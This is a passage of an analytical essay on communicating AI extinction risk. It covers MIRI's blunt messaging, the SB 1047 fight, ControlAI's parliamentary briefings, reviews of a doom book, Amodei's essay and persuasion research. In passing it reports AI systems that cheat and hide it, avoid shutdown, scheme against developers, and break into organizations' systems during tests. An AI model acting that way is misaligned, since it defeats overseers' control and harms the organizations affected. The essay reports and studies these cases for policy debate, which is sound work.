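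Soares replies that the endorsements would have surprised him even if he had chosen only the best ones, because such people usually don't praise such books at all. That is a good reason to think some serious people will listen to the blunt version. It is weaker evidence about politicians, who mostly kept quiet and who risk more by endorsing such a book than a retired economist does.

None of this evidence compares a blunt message with a mild one. A story from a volunteer at PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, comes a little closer. The volunteer once believed that people's reasons for joining didn't matter, because they would come to accept the concern about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. PauseAI then persuaded the organizers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000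 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little media attention.

The volunteer now wants extinction at the front of everything PauseAI does. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, its signs, speeches and a comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care. The volunteer admits not knowing why the artists didn't respond. They may have disliked an outside group, or wanted payment for their work instead of a pause. PauseAI also didn't send a message about extinction to a similar group of artists for comparison. Still, the story counts against the idea that a milder subject will always recruit more people.

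### The fight over SB 1047

The longest argument under Soares's post concerns SB 1047, a California bill that, in his unflattering summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were helping to draft it to describe AI explicitly as an extinction threat and to propose rules strong enough to avert it, but they didn't. The legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

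One of those friends concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that AI regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would protect established tech companies from new competitors. He thought these politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction. They took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and its contents encouraged that impression. Soares writes that it looks "fishy" to ask for annual reports if you expect AI to kill everybody, and that people can often tell.

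Soares concedes that the veto doesn't settle the matter, since he and his friend could each explain it. Evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that this ratio differs from 1:

P(veto | the bill was too bold) / P(veto | the bill was too timid)

If both theories gave the veto a 60% chance, the ratio is exactly 1, and neither of them should have become more confident.

Another of Soares's examples counts somewhat against him. After Vance had read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares thought this was a good sign because Vance was engaging with the real problem, while some of Soares's friends thought it meant Vance intended to race. Either way, Vance had read the extinction argument in detail and still raised China, so confusion about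 what regulation is for can't be the whole reason politicians oppose it.

Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been less likely to pass, because opponents would have found it easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. He thought it surely would not have been the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it and, he suspected, persuaded Newsom to veto it.

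Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with more restrictions. His would have focused on what scientists and industry leaders were calling a looming danger, and tried to address it. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public discussion, though he warned that he might be remembering himself too favorably. If he remembers correctly, he and Shlegeris roughly agreed about the bill's chances.

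Soares thinks the actual bill's effect on the conversation was somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because leaving extinction out implied that people who mention it can't expect to be taken seriously and that annual reports would be roughly enough to handle the problem. He suspects the fight also hardened Cruz, Vance and some senior Democrats against regulation. Shlegeris, by contrast, thinks the bill's provisions would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. A third commenter agreed with Shlegeris that a stronger bill wasn't politically feasible, but thought no bill would have been better than what happened.

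Another commenter described two ways campaigners can fail. They can lose the argument by attracting ridicule and powerful enemies, or the argument may never take place because busy politicians nod politely and do nothing. Boldness makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely. The commenter thought the second was the bigger danger in 2025, which is plausible for a book or a speech. For SB 1047, the first was probably the bigger danger, because a legislature was already voting and the companies were already fighting back.

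By the summer of 2025, the friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was less certain. The book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of where the Overton window was. But they still weren't convinced that the bill should have been bolder, since a message that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

Shlegeris doubted that the people giving the warnings deserved much credit, because he thought the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely as a result of AI becoming more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive as early as the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before the releases of late 2024 and early 2025 that alarmed many people. In his experience, stories about an AI that cheats and hides it, or that avoids being switched off, move the window at least as much as new capabilities do. Somebody also has to bring those stories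 to politicians, and he guesses that blunt people move the window further than less blunt ones.

### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has tried something close to Soares's approach on a large number of politicians. It began briefing members of the UK's parliaments in late 2024, with no inside contacts, and asked them to support a public statement. The statement has three parts:

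- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The UK should introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems.

When ControlAI first showed the text to some staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work for ControlAI, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that a third of the lawmakers she met did sign. She counts signatures because politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was a waste of time.

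The campaign kept growing. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 14 of them with staff only. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, May 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Of the 125 supporters at that point, 93 sat in Westminster, split roughly equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) has the latest published total, from the end of July.

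| Date | Briefings | Supporters of the statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers | 1 in 3 of those briefed | García Martínez |
| February 2026 | 126 with lawmakers, 14 with staff only | More than 100 | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | No figure | More than 125 | Fortune |

This is the best evidence for Soares's claim that people underrate how palatable the subject is. The staffers and MPs made a clear prediction, and more than a hundred of their colleagues proved it wrong. One of those colleagues is Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI and the ControlAI recruit most likely to reassure anyone worried about looking like a crank.

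But the statement commits signatories to less than Soares would ask. Its sentence about extinction reports what experts have said, which is true whatever the signatory believes. A lawmaker who only wants the government to keep its promise about regulation could sign it honestly.

ControlAI chose this approach deliberately. García Martínez advises against telling a lawmaker that "AI poses an extinction risk", because the lawmaker will ask "How so?", and an adviser with no authority of her own then has to prove it. Instead, she reads out the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety and hands over the list of names. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, points out the heads of the AI companies, and lets the lawmaker read the list. Some lawmakers are taken aback, and she says she was too. She waits until then to explain how developers train AI, why they don't fully understand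 the result, and what experiments have found about systems that scheme against their developers.

If the lawmaker suspects that the companies are exaggerating the danger to attract investors, she replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees have been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. So ControlAI opens with extinction, as Soares wants, but relies on other people's confidence rather than its own. Its results support raising the subject openly, but they don't show that lawmakers would respond as well to someone who told them to expect extinction.

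Factors other than the wording may also explain the signatures. By lgonza's count, about 48.5% of lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, compared with a third in the first account. The statement stayed the same, so something else must have improved. García Martínez had refined her explanations, and she says the first ten signatures were the hardest. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Some signed without meeting ControlAI. If 48.5% of the roughly 160 meetings had led to a signature, they would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures.

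ControlAI has no comparison group of lawmakers whom the same people briefed on bioweapons or job losses instead, with the same number of follow-up emails and a similar request. The lawmakers who agreed to meet were presumably also more interested than those who didn't. Even if ControlAI had randomly split its 126 lawmakers into two equal groups and opened with extinction for only one, it could have reliably detected only a large difference in the share who signed, about 25 percentage points or more.

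lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year with roughly three people working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, with well-connected leaders and public opinion on its side. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has averaged about 45 lawmakers a year. The comparison shows that ControlAI works fast for its size, but it can't show what the word "extinction" contributed, because the campaigns had different subjects, methods and demands.

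The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They also warn that some of these lawmakers might have reached similar views anyway, and that signatures aren't policy.

### From signatures to legislation

Some of the signatories did act. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that dealt with superintelligence. In one of them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He then quoted the statement from the Center for AI Safety, as García Martínez does in her briefings. He had clearly taken up the message, but a speech prepared with an advocacy group's help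 is weak evidence that he had weighed the objections.

In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency, a power similar to MIRI's off-switch. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government later rejected the idea of a kill switch. There were similar efforts abroad. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where MIRI also testified.

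In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is a lot of support for such a drastic demand, not far below the 93 Westminster members who had signed the milder statement by May. But it was a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. Mondaq listed its second reading for 13 November and thought it unlikely to get much further.

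Most of the lawmakers ControlAI had won over were not ministers. lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Ministers may have had other reasons to refuse a ban, but they had heard much more from the companies.

Events probably explain much of what happened in September 2026, which bears on Shlegeris's point about what moves the Overton window. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company that summer, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents Sobel's bill as following those incidents, and Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) links the British and American bills to growing fear of AI escaping human control.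 MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's office gave the incidents as the reason for his bill.

The incidents can't explain the 125 signatures ControlAI had by early May. Earlier progress in AI might, and García Martínez herself partly credits deepfakes and the visible speed of development. The briefings and the events probably helped each other. Sobel supported ControlAI's campaign and had proposed emergency powers months before the incidents, so he was already working on the issue when they made the news, and ControlAI could supply a bill.

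The bill also shows that a ban doesn't have to be based on the risk of extinction. It defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the UK's security by displacing or disabling the relevant human authorities, so a legislator could vote for a ban without expecting anyone to die. This counts against MIRI's claim that legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that everyone would be killed, but neither the British nor the American bill had passed, so MIRI could still be right. ControlAI itself is blunter in the press. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat and that only a worldwide prohibition can prevent it.

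Later in 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was in danger of moving beyond human control, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, so its arguments may have influenced him. But he cited the government's own AI Security Institute, which he said believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. He added that AI capable of building better AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", and he described the danger as "significant harm".

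## The case for leaving the question open

Many people who fear AI extinction want everyone to talk about it much as Burnham did, giving a serious warning and admitting the uncertainty. Some think this is the honest way to describe something nobody understands well. Others worry that confident forecasts of doom reduce the public's trust, or that listeners dismiss claims too far from what they already think. The argument from honesty would hold even if certainty persuaded more people, while the other two depend on how audiences respond.

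### Reviewers who share the worry

Some of the most detailed criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from people who also fear superintelligence. Clara Collier, who says she shares that fear, reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. She objects that its near-certainty rests on a premise Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend, which is that AI will go very quickly from below human ability to far above it (a "fast takeoff"). In that case people would get one attempt at aligning a superintelligence and could learn little beforehand from weaker systems, whereas more continuous progress would give them several attempts and let them learn from their mistakes.

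Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Collier's review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms found her review disappointing but agreed that details matter. Collier conceded in the comments that her wording had been too extreme. She still maintains that the danger described in the book makes sense only if the first AI with general human-level ability differs radically from the systems before it.

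The dispute is technical, but it affects what the public should ask for. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. That is a reasonable demand if a single system could suddenly escape all control. Researchers who expect several competing AIs to become dangerous over years think there will be chances to catch them misbehaving, so they put more faith in testing and oversight. A reader who remembers only the prediction that everyone dies cannot choose between these programmes.

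The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2025), puts his own p(doom) below 25% and guesses that MIRI's is about 95 to 99%. He describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as "uncertain and confused" and looking for the least bad small steps. He also observes that both camps refuse to change their message for publicity, and that each believes its own message is the better publicity. That coincidence is a good reason to be suspicious when either camp claims that its honest opinion is also the more effective message.

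William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, gives a range of 1% to 40% for the probability of an AI takeover and recommends trying many partial remedies at once. He explained this in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He objects that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will give readers a bad strategic picture. They might neglect easier measures, or decide that a worldwide ban will never happen and that working on the problem is pointless. But he adds that these effects don't excuse being misleading about one's views, and he is agnostic about whether the book does more good than harm.

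Readers can reject the book's confidence and still value the book. Alexander recommends it to ordinary readers. Shlegeris, who wasn't persuaded of its thesis, writes in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that its first two parts are the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. Collier disagrees, saying she cares less about whether the book raises awareness than about whether its arguments are solid.

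The honesty argument is about sincerity, so it applies to people who are unsure and gives Yudkowsky and Soares no reason to sound less sure than they are. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He grants that the two are overconfident but thinks people should say what they believe. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* goes further and treats the truth of the central claim as the only question that matters.

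A stricter rule would also require a confident speaker to report that other researchers disagree. Most listeners can't judge the technical arguments, so researchers' opinions are among the few pieces of evidence they can use. A speaker could say, "I think this would almost certainly kill us. Most researchers put the chance at 5 or 10%, and here is why I think they're wrong." This discloses both the belief and the disagreement, but it is too long for a book title.

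### Confidence about something that has never happened

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that this doesn't rule out being sure what one would do, because an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it isn't. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though no physicist can predict where each molecule will end up.

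Soares made a related argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He thinks a good outcome requires several things to go right, including the technical work, the conduct of the organization that builds the AI, and the state of the world around it. Failure at any one could be enough for ruin. Suppose there are three such conditions and each has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which leaves an 87.5% chance of ruin.

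This reverses the four-step chain, in which disaster needed every step to hold. Both calculations are valid, but the answer depends heavily on whether someone lists the things that have to go wrong or the things that have to go right, and a person free to choose the list can get nearly any number.

In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, lists the assumptions he thinks MacAskill's relative optimism requires. He acknowledges that pointing out how seldom five claims are all true would be a fallacy, so he says only that it's hard to be more than 90% confident in the whole set, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. He compares this to a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing, which no one would let their family board. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance and that he hadn't criticized that claim.

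So the plane analogy supports alarm but not near-certainty. The ice cube analogy is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares need, but people are sure that ice melts because they have seen it happen many times and have a well-tested theory of why. Confidence about superintelligence has to come from the argument alone. That is possible in principle, but it makes each disputed premise matter a great deal, and several reviewers, including Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, think important premises remain open.

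### Amodei's warning against "doomerism"

Dario Amodei, a prominent advocate of acknowledging uncertainty about AI's risks, is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the technology. On 26 January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on those risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). It sets out some rules for discussing them. One is "Avoid doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. Another is "Acknowledge uncertainty", and he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

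Amodei also objects to near-certainty on technical grounds. Because power helps with almost any goal, pessimists expect an AI trained on many tasks to learn to seek it everywhere. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. The argument assumes that an AI pursues a single narrow goal with total consistency, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong.

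He still sees a real risk that a model will fail in some such way as concluding from science fiction that AIs are supposed to rebel, or deciding that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. He says that a competent official might call powerful AI the most serious national security threat in a century. His message leaves the question open but expresses a lot of alarm, and he says he wants to "jolt people awake".

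Bensinger thinks Anthropic is not candid enough about AI risk. He judges a company's candour by the average of what it tells the public, weighted by how visible it makes each statement, so a frightening paragraph deep inside a long essay counts for little. He points out that Amodei was answering an interviewer when he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and that few people outside the field would know what the phrase meant. Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks are "abstract and distant", even though Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive within a year or two.

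Bensinger says that a company could be this candid while still believing it can solve alignment, and he isn't asking Anthropic to call the situation hopeless. His test is sensible, but he applies it by choosing examples. To get an answer from it, someone would have to collect Anthropic's statements, estimate how many people saw each one and rate how alarming each was. Bensinger is also hardly neutral, since he has worked at MIRI for 13 years and Amodei's essay criticizes a view close to MIRI's.

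In Shapira's programme *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Bensinger's colleague Harlan Stewart discusses what the programme calls the "inevitability" strawman. Their objection to the word is fair, since Yudkowsky and Soares predict doom only if someone builds superintelligence.

Amodei writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. Anyone who accepted both that claim and the claim in the book's title would have to conclude that doom is more or less inevitable. But Amodei shows much less humility about whether governments could agree to stop than he asks for about whether AI will kill people. His claim is a confident forecast about something nobody has seriously tried, and Bensinger argues that a belief like that can easily fulfil itself.

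### When the disaster doesn't come

People have heard many predictions of catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) mentions the Y2K bug and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply. It also recounts that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

How much trust should a failed warning cost? Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker understands AI and that the speaker is just guessing. If the speaker is guessing, the true chance of extinction in the next three years is, say, 1%. After three years in which nothing terrible happens, the listener's confidence that the speaker understood AI should be:

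- if the speaker had said 95%: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%
- if the speaker had said 10%: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%

A speaker who presumes extinction loses far more credibility if the forecast fails than one who leaves the question open. The speaker also can't gain credibility if the forecast comes true, because nobody would be left alive to give it. Only smaller predictions along the way can add to the speaker's credibility, such as that AI systems will deceive their developers or break into other computers.

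This applies only to forecasts with a date. The estimate of 70% within three years attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI is exposed to it, although his condition about regulation would give him some protection. The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* isn't exposed until someone builds it. That protects the claim from the fate of the 2010 prediction but invites the complaint that it can't be falsified, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make in their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and open it by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

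Years without a disaster also don't prove that a warning was wrong, because people may have prevented the disaster by acting on the warning. Programmers, for example, spent a great deal of time fixing old software before 2000. Alexander complains that some people treat one failed prediction as proof that all predictions fail. He says that without a habit of ignoring speculative dangers, people would have upended society dozens of times for disasters that never came. The panic about overpopulation did lead governments to sterilize millions of people by force. But the habit of ignoring speculative dangers also left the United States unprepared for COVID when it was still confined to China. Shariatmadari concedes that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

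Amodei believes that overconfidence has already set back AI safety. In his account, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using off-putting language and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and by 2025 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

He gives no evidence that the language caused the change, and his essay contains a competing explanation. Anthropic has pushed for chip export controls and what he calls judicious regulation, in the measured tone he recommends. American policymakers have largely rejected those too, which he attributes to the trillions of dollars at stake. If money was enough to defeat these mild proposals, it may also have defeated the bolder ones, whatever anyone had said in 2023.

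MacAskill once tried to interest a donor who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. The conversation went nowhere because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was largely to blame. If he's right, the article may have cost the field an enormous amount of funding. But the donor already believed in the danger and was put off by the proposed remedy, so the story is better evidence against leading with a call for a shutdown than against stating a high probability of extinction.

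### Claims far from the listener's own view

*Communicator discrepancy, source credibility, and opinion change* (1966), by Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko, reports a well-known experiment on how people respond to a message that is far from what they already think. Students read an essay arguing that people need less sleep than they suppose. Different versions recommended different amounts, from eight hours a night down to none. Some students read that the writer was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was the director of a YMCA.

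More extreme recommendations moved the students further up to a point, and less beyond it. The YMCA director had the most influence when he recommended three hours, and less when he went lower. The Nobel laureate could go down to one hour before his influence began to fall.

This suggests that people with the most authority, such as Hinton, himself a Nobel laureate, are best placed to make extreme claims about AI. An unknown campaigner should probably make a less extreme claim. The comparison isn't exact, because the students could check the advice against their own experience of sleep, whereas nobody has experience of superintelligence. People judging claims about superintelligence may therefore rely more on the speaker's credentials, or on how much the claims sound like science fiction.

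Later research on advice describes the listener's reaction with a weight:

new view = old view + weight × (speaker's view − old view)

In *Receiving other people's advice* (2004), Ilan Yaniv had people answer factual questions, showed them someone else's answer and let them revise their own. He measured the weight they gave to this advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. They generally trusted themselves more than the adviser, and they gave advice less weight the further it was from their first answer.

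A hypothetical listener puts the chance of extinction at 5%. The listener gives a weight of 0.1 to one speaker's estimate of 95% and a weight of 0.5 to another's estimate of 30%.

- 95% speaker: 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 14%
- 30% speaker: 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5%

The moderate speaker wins narrowly, and only because the listener trusts them five times as much. The table shows the listener's final position at other trust weights.

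| Weight given to the speaker | After hearing 95% | After hearing 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 7.5% |
| 0.14 | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 32% | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 1.00 | 95% | 30% |

The result reverses if the listener gives the confident speaker a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.10, or if the moderate speaker's weight drops below 0.36. The confident speaker moves this listener further whenever their weight is more than about 28% of the moderate speaker's (25 / 90). For a listener who already puts the chance at 20%, the threshold is only about 13%. So the persuasion argument is strongest for sceptical audiences and weakens as the public becomes more worried.

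Yaniv's finding that distant advice gets less weight therefore doesn't settle which speaker would do better. A more distant speaker moves the listener less only if the weight falls faster than the distance grows. It evidently did at the extreme end of the sleep experiment, but nobody knows whether it does for AI extinction. A weight of 0.5 may also be too high. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, in *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009), note that the average in such studies is often about 0.3. At that weight, the 30% speaker would bring the listener to 12.5%, which is below 14%.

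Soll and Larrick also show that averages like this can mislead, because many people either stick with their own answer or move a long way. An average of 14% after hearing the 95% speaker could mean that every listener moved a little, or that one in ten was completely convinced and the rest didn't move. A campaign that needs volunteers might prefer a few fully convinced listeners, while a politician who needs a majority might prefer a small shift in everyone.

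None of this entitles an honest speaker to change the number they give. But an organization can reasonably use it to choose which members to send to a sceptical audience, as long as each of them says what they think.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers often sound surer than they are because they fear that doubt will make them look weak. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, including one on the BBC News website. The 5,780 participants saw figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague verbal statements that the figure might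 be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

This is encouraging for leaving the question of extinction open, but a migration figure with a margin of error is very different from a forecast on which experts differ by a factor of 50. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice sorted earlier experiments by the kind of uncertainty. Error ranges usually had a neutral or positive effect on audiences, while disagreement among experts, the main kind of uncertainty about AI extinction, was the most likely to have a negative effect.

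Climate research gives a closer comparison because it also concerns the future. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues showed Americans predictions about rising sea levels. Those who saw both a best and a worst case trusted the scientists more than those who saw a single prediction. The benefit disappeared when participants also read that nobody could fully quantify the damage because storm surges are unpredictable. For AI extinction, people might accept "somewhere between 5% and 40%" more readily than "nobody knows", though both leave the question open.

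Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, told people about evidence that eye protection reduces infection. People who also learned that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. Those told nothing about its quality reacted much like those told it was high. If the same is true of AI, speakers who don't mention that their evidence is weak would be trusted more than the evidence warrants, while those who admit it would lose trust. The case for leaving the question open would then rest less on persuasion and more on honesty.

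### Uncertainty as permission to wait

Even a listener who trusts an uncertain speaker may decide to do nothing until the experts agree. Alexander thinks people normally respond this way. When they hear that falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates each have perhaps a 5 or 10% chance of ruining everything, they wait for firmer evidence, and he admits that he does too. Someone who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has to explain why this danger deserves attention when the many others can wait.

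An article in Lawfare has already used Amodei's essay to argue for restraint. It quoted his call to acknowledge uncertainty and used it to criticize many state and federal AI bills for treating AI as a static, uniform technology. Amodei draws a similar conclusion. He wants limited rules for now, while people find out whether there is evidence to support stronger ones, and he thinks there is a decent chance that much more significant action will eventually be justified.

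Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying". He notes that Amodei writes about "autonomy" risks rather than "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", and argues that this makes the warning easy to ignore for people who would rather not listen. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher whom Bensinger quotes, worries that someone who skims Amodei's essay won't realize what Amodei thinks is at stake.

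But uncertainty doesn't imply that we should wait. Waiting makes sense when a mistake is easy to correct or when better evidence will arrive in time, and extinction can't be corrected at all. Someone who treats extinction as an open question can say this, and can also say what evidence would justify stronger measures and who should be looking for it. Amodei does some of this. He asks for evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" but doesn't say how much would be enough, so a politician who wanted to wait could keep finding the evidence insufficient.

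The exchange between Bensinger and MacAskill shows how easily even specialists can misread a qualified message. MacAskill wrote in his review that the risk of misaligned AI takeover is "enormously important", but Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill replied that he didn't think that. He considers the current situation crazy and wants governments to have the option of slowing AI down.

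Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had misread the text. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, but still expected most readers of the review to react much as he had. MacAskill himself sympathized somewhat with the complaint of a "missing mood", since many readers wouldn't know his broader views. It seems that speakers who are uncertain but want action have to ask for it explicitly.

### Numbers that look like measurements

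In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using p(doom) to make vague language about AI risk more precise. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past journeys, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but estimates of AI extinction have neither a record of similar cases nor an accepted theory behind them. They are personal judgements, although a figure such as 12% looks like a measurement. Even Amodei, who is otherwise cautious, writes that misalignment has a "measurable probability", although no one has found a way to measure it.

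This complaint applies to moderate speakers at least as much as to confident ones. Alexander calls MIRI "cagey" about its probability, while people who want to sound careful tend to say 5%, 10% or 25%. It can be hard to tell what even one person's estimate is. MacAskill gives 1 to 10% in one place and uses a range up to 40% in another, where he was also describing the views of more pessimistic colleagues. He says the figure depends on exactly what one means by the risk.

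Dropping the numbers would also make it harder for readers to tell how large a risk the writer means. Bensinger explained that "enormously important" could have been a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance, because a risk that small would still be among the most serious that society faces. Shlegeris thought MacAskill's real estimate was perhaps 5%, which is 500 times higher. A rough range in the same sentence, labelled as only a personal judgement, would have ruled out Bensinger's reading.

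## The case for starting from concerns people already have

A speaker who gives a careful range for the risk of extinction is still asking people to think about extinction, and some campaigners would rather start with something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the most detailed case for starting with concerns people already have. They believe that AI could kill everyone and want laws to prevent it, but they think the way to get those laws is to talk to the public about jobs and children.

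Their argument comes to this:

1. Politicians won't impose strong rules on AI companies unless many voters care about AI.
2. Warnings about extinction don't make many voters care.
3. Warnings about proximate harms, meaning those that are present or near, can do so.
4. Rules that politicians adopt because of proximate harms can also reduce the risk of extinction.

The first step is about salience, or how high people rank an issue among their concerns. Most people tell pollsters they want strong regulation of AI, but few rank it near the top. Politicians can therefore listen to lobbyists on AI without losing many votes, and the American AI industry has many lobbyists. ControlAI's work in Britain shows that a campaign can win over a fair number of politicians without a mass movement, but it hasn't yet led to a law.

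The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which try to influence the public or policymakers. They know how to test messages, but they also have a professional interest in concluding that the public needs a campaign.

### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach's team explain the failure of extinction warnings with three findings from psychology. All three come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to messages about AI.

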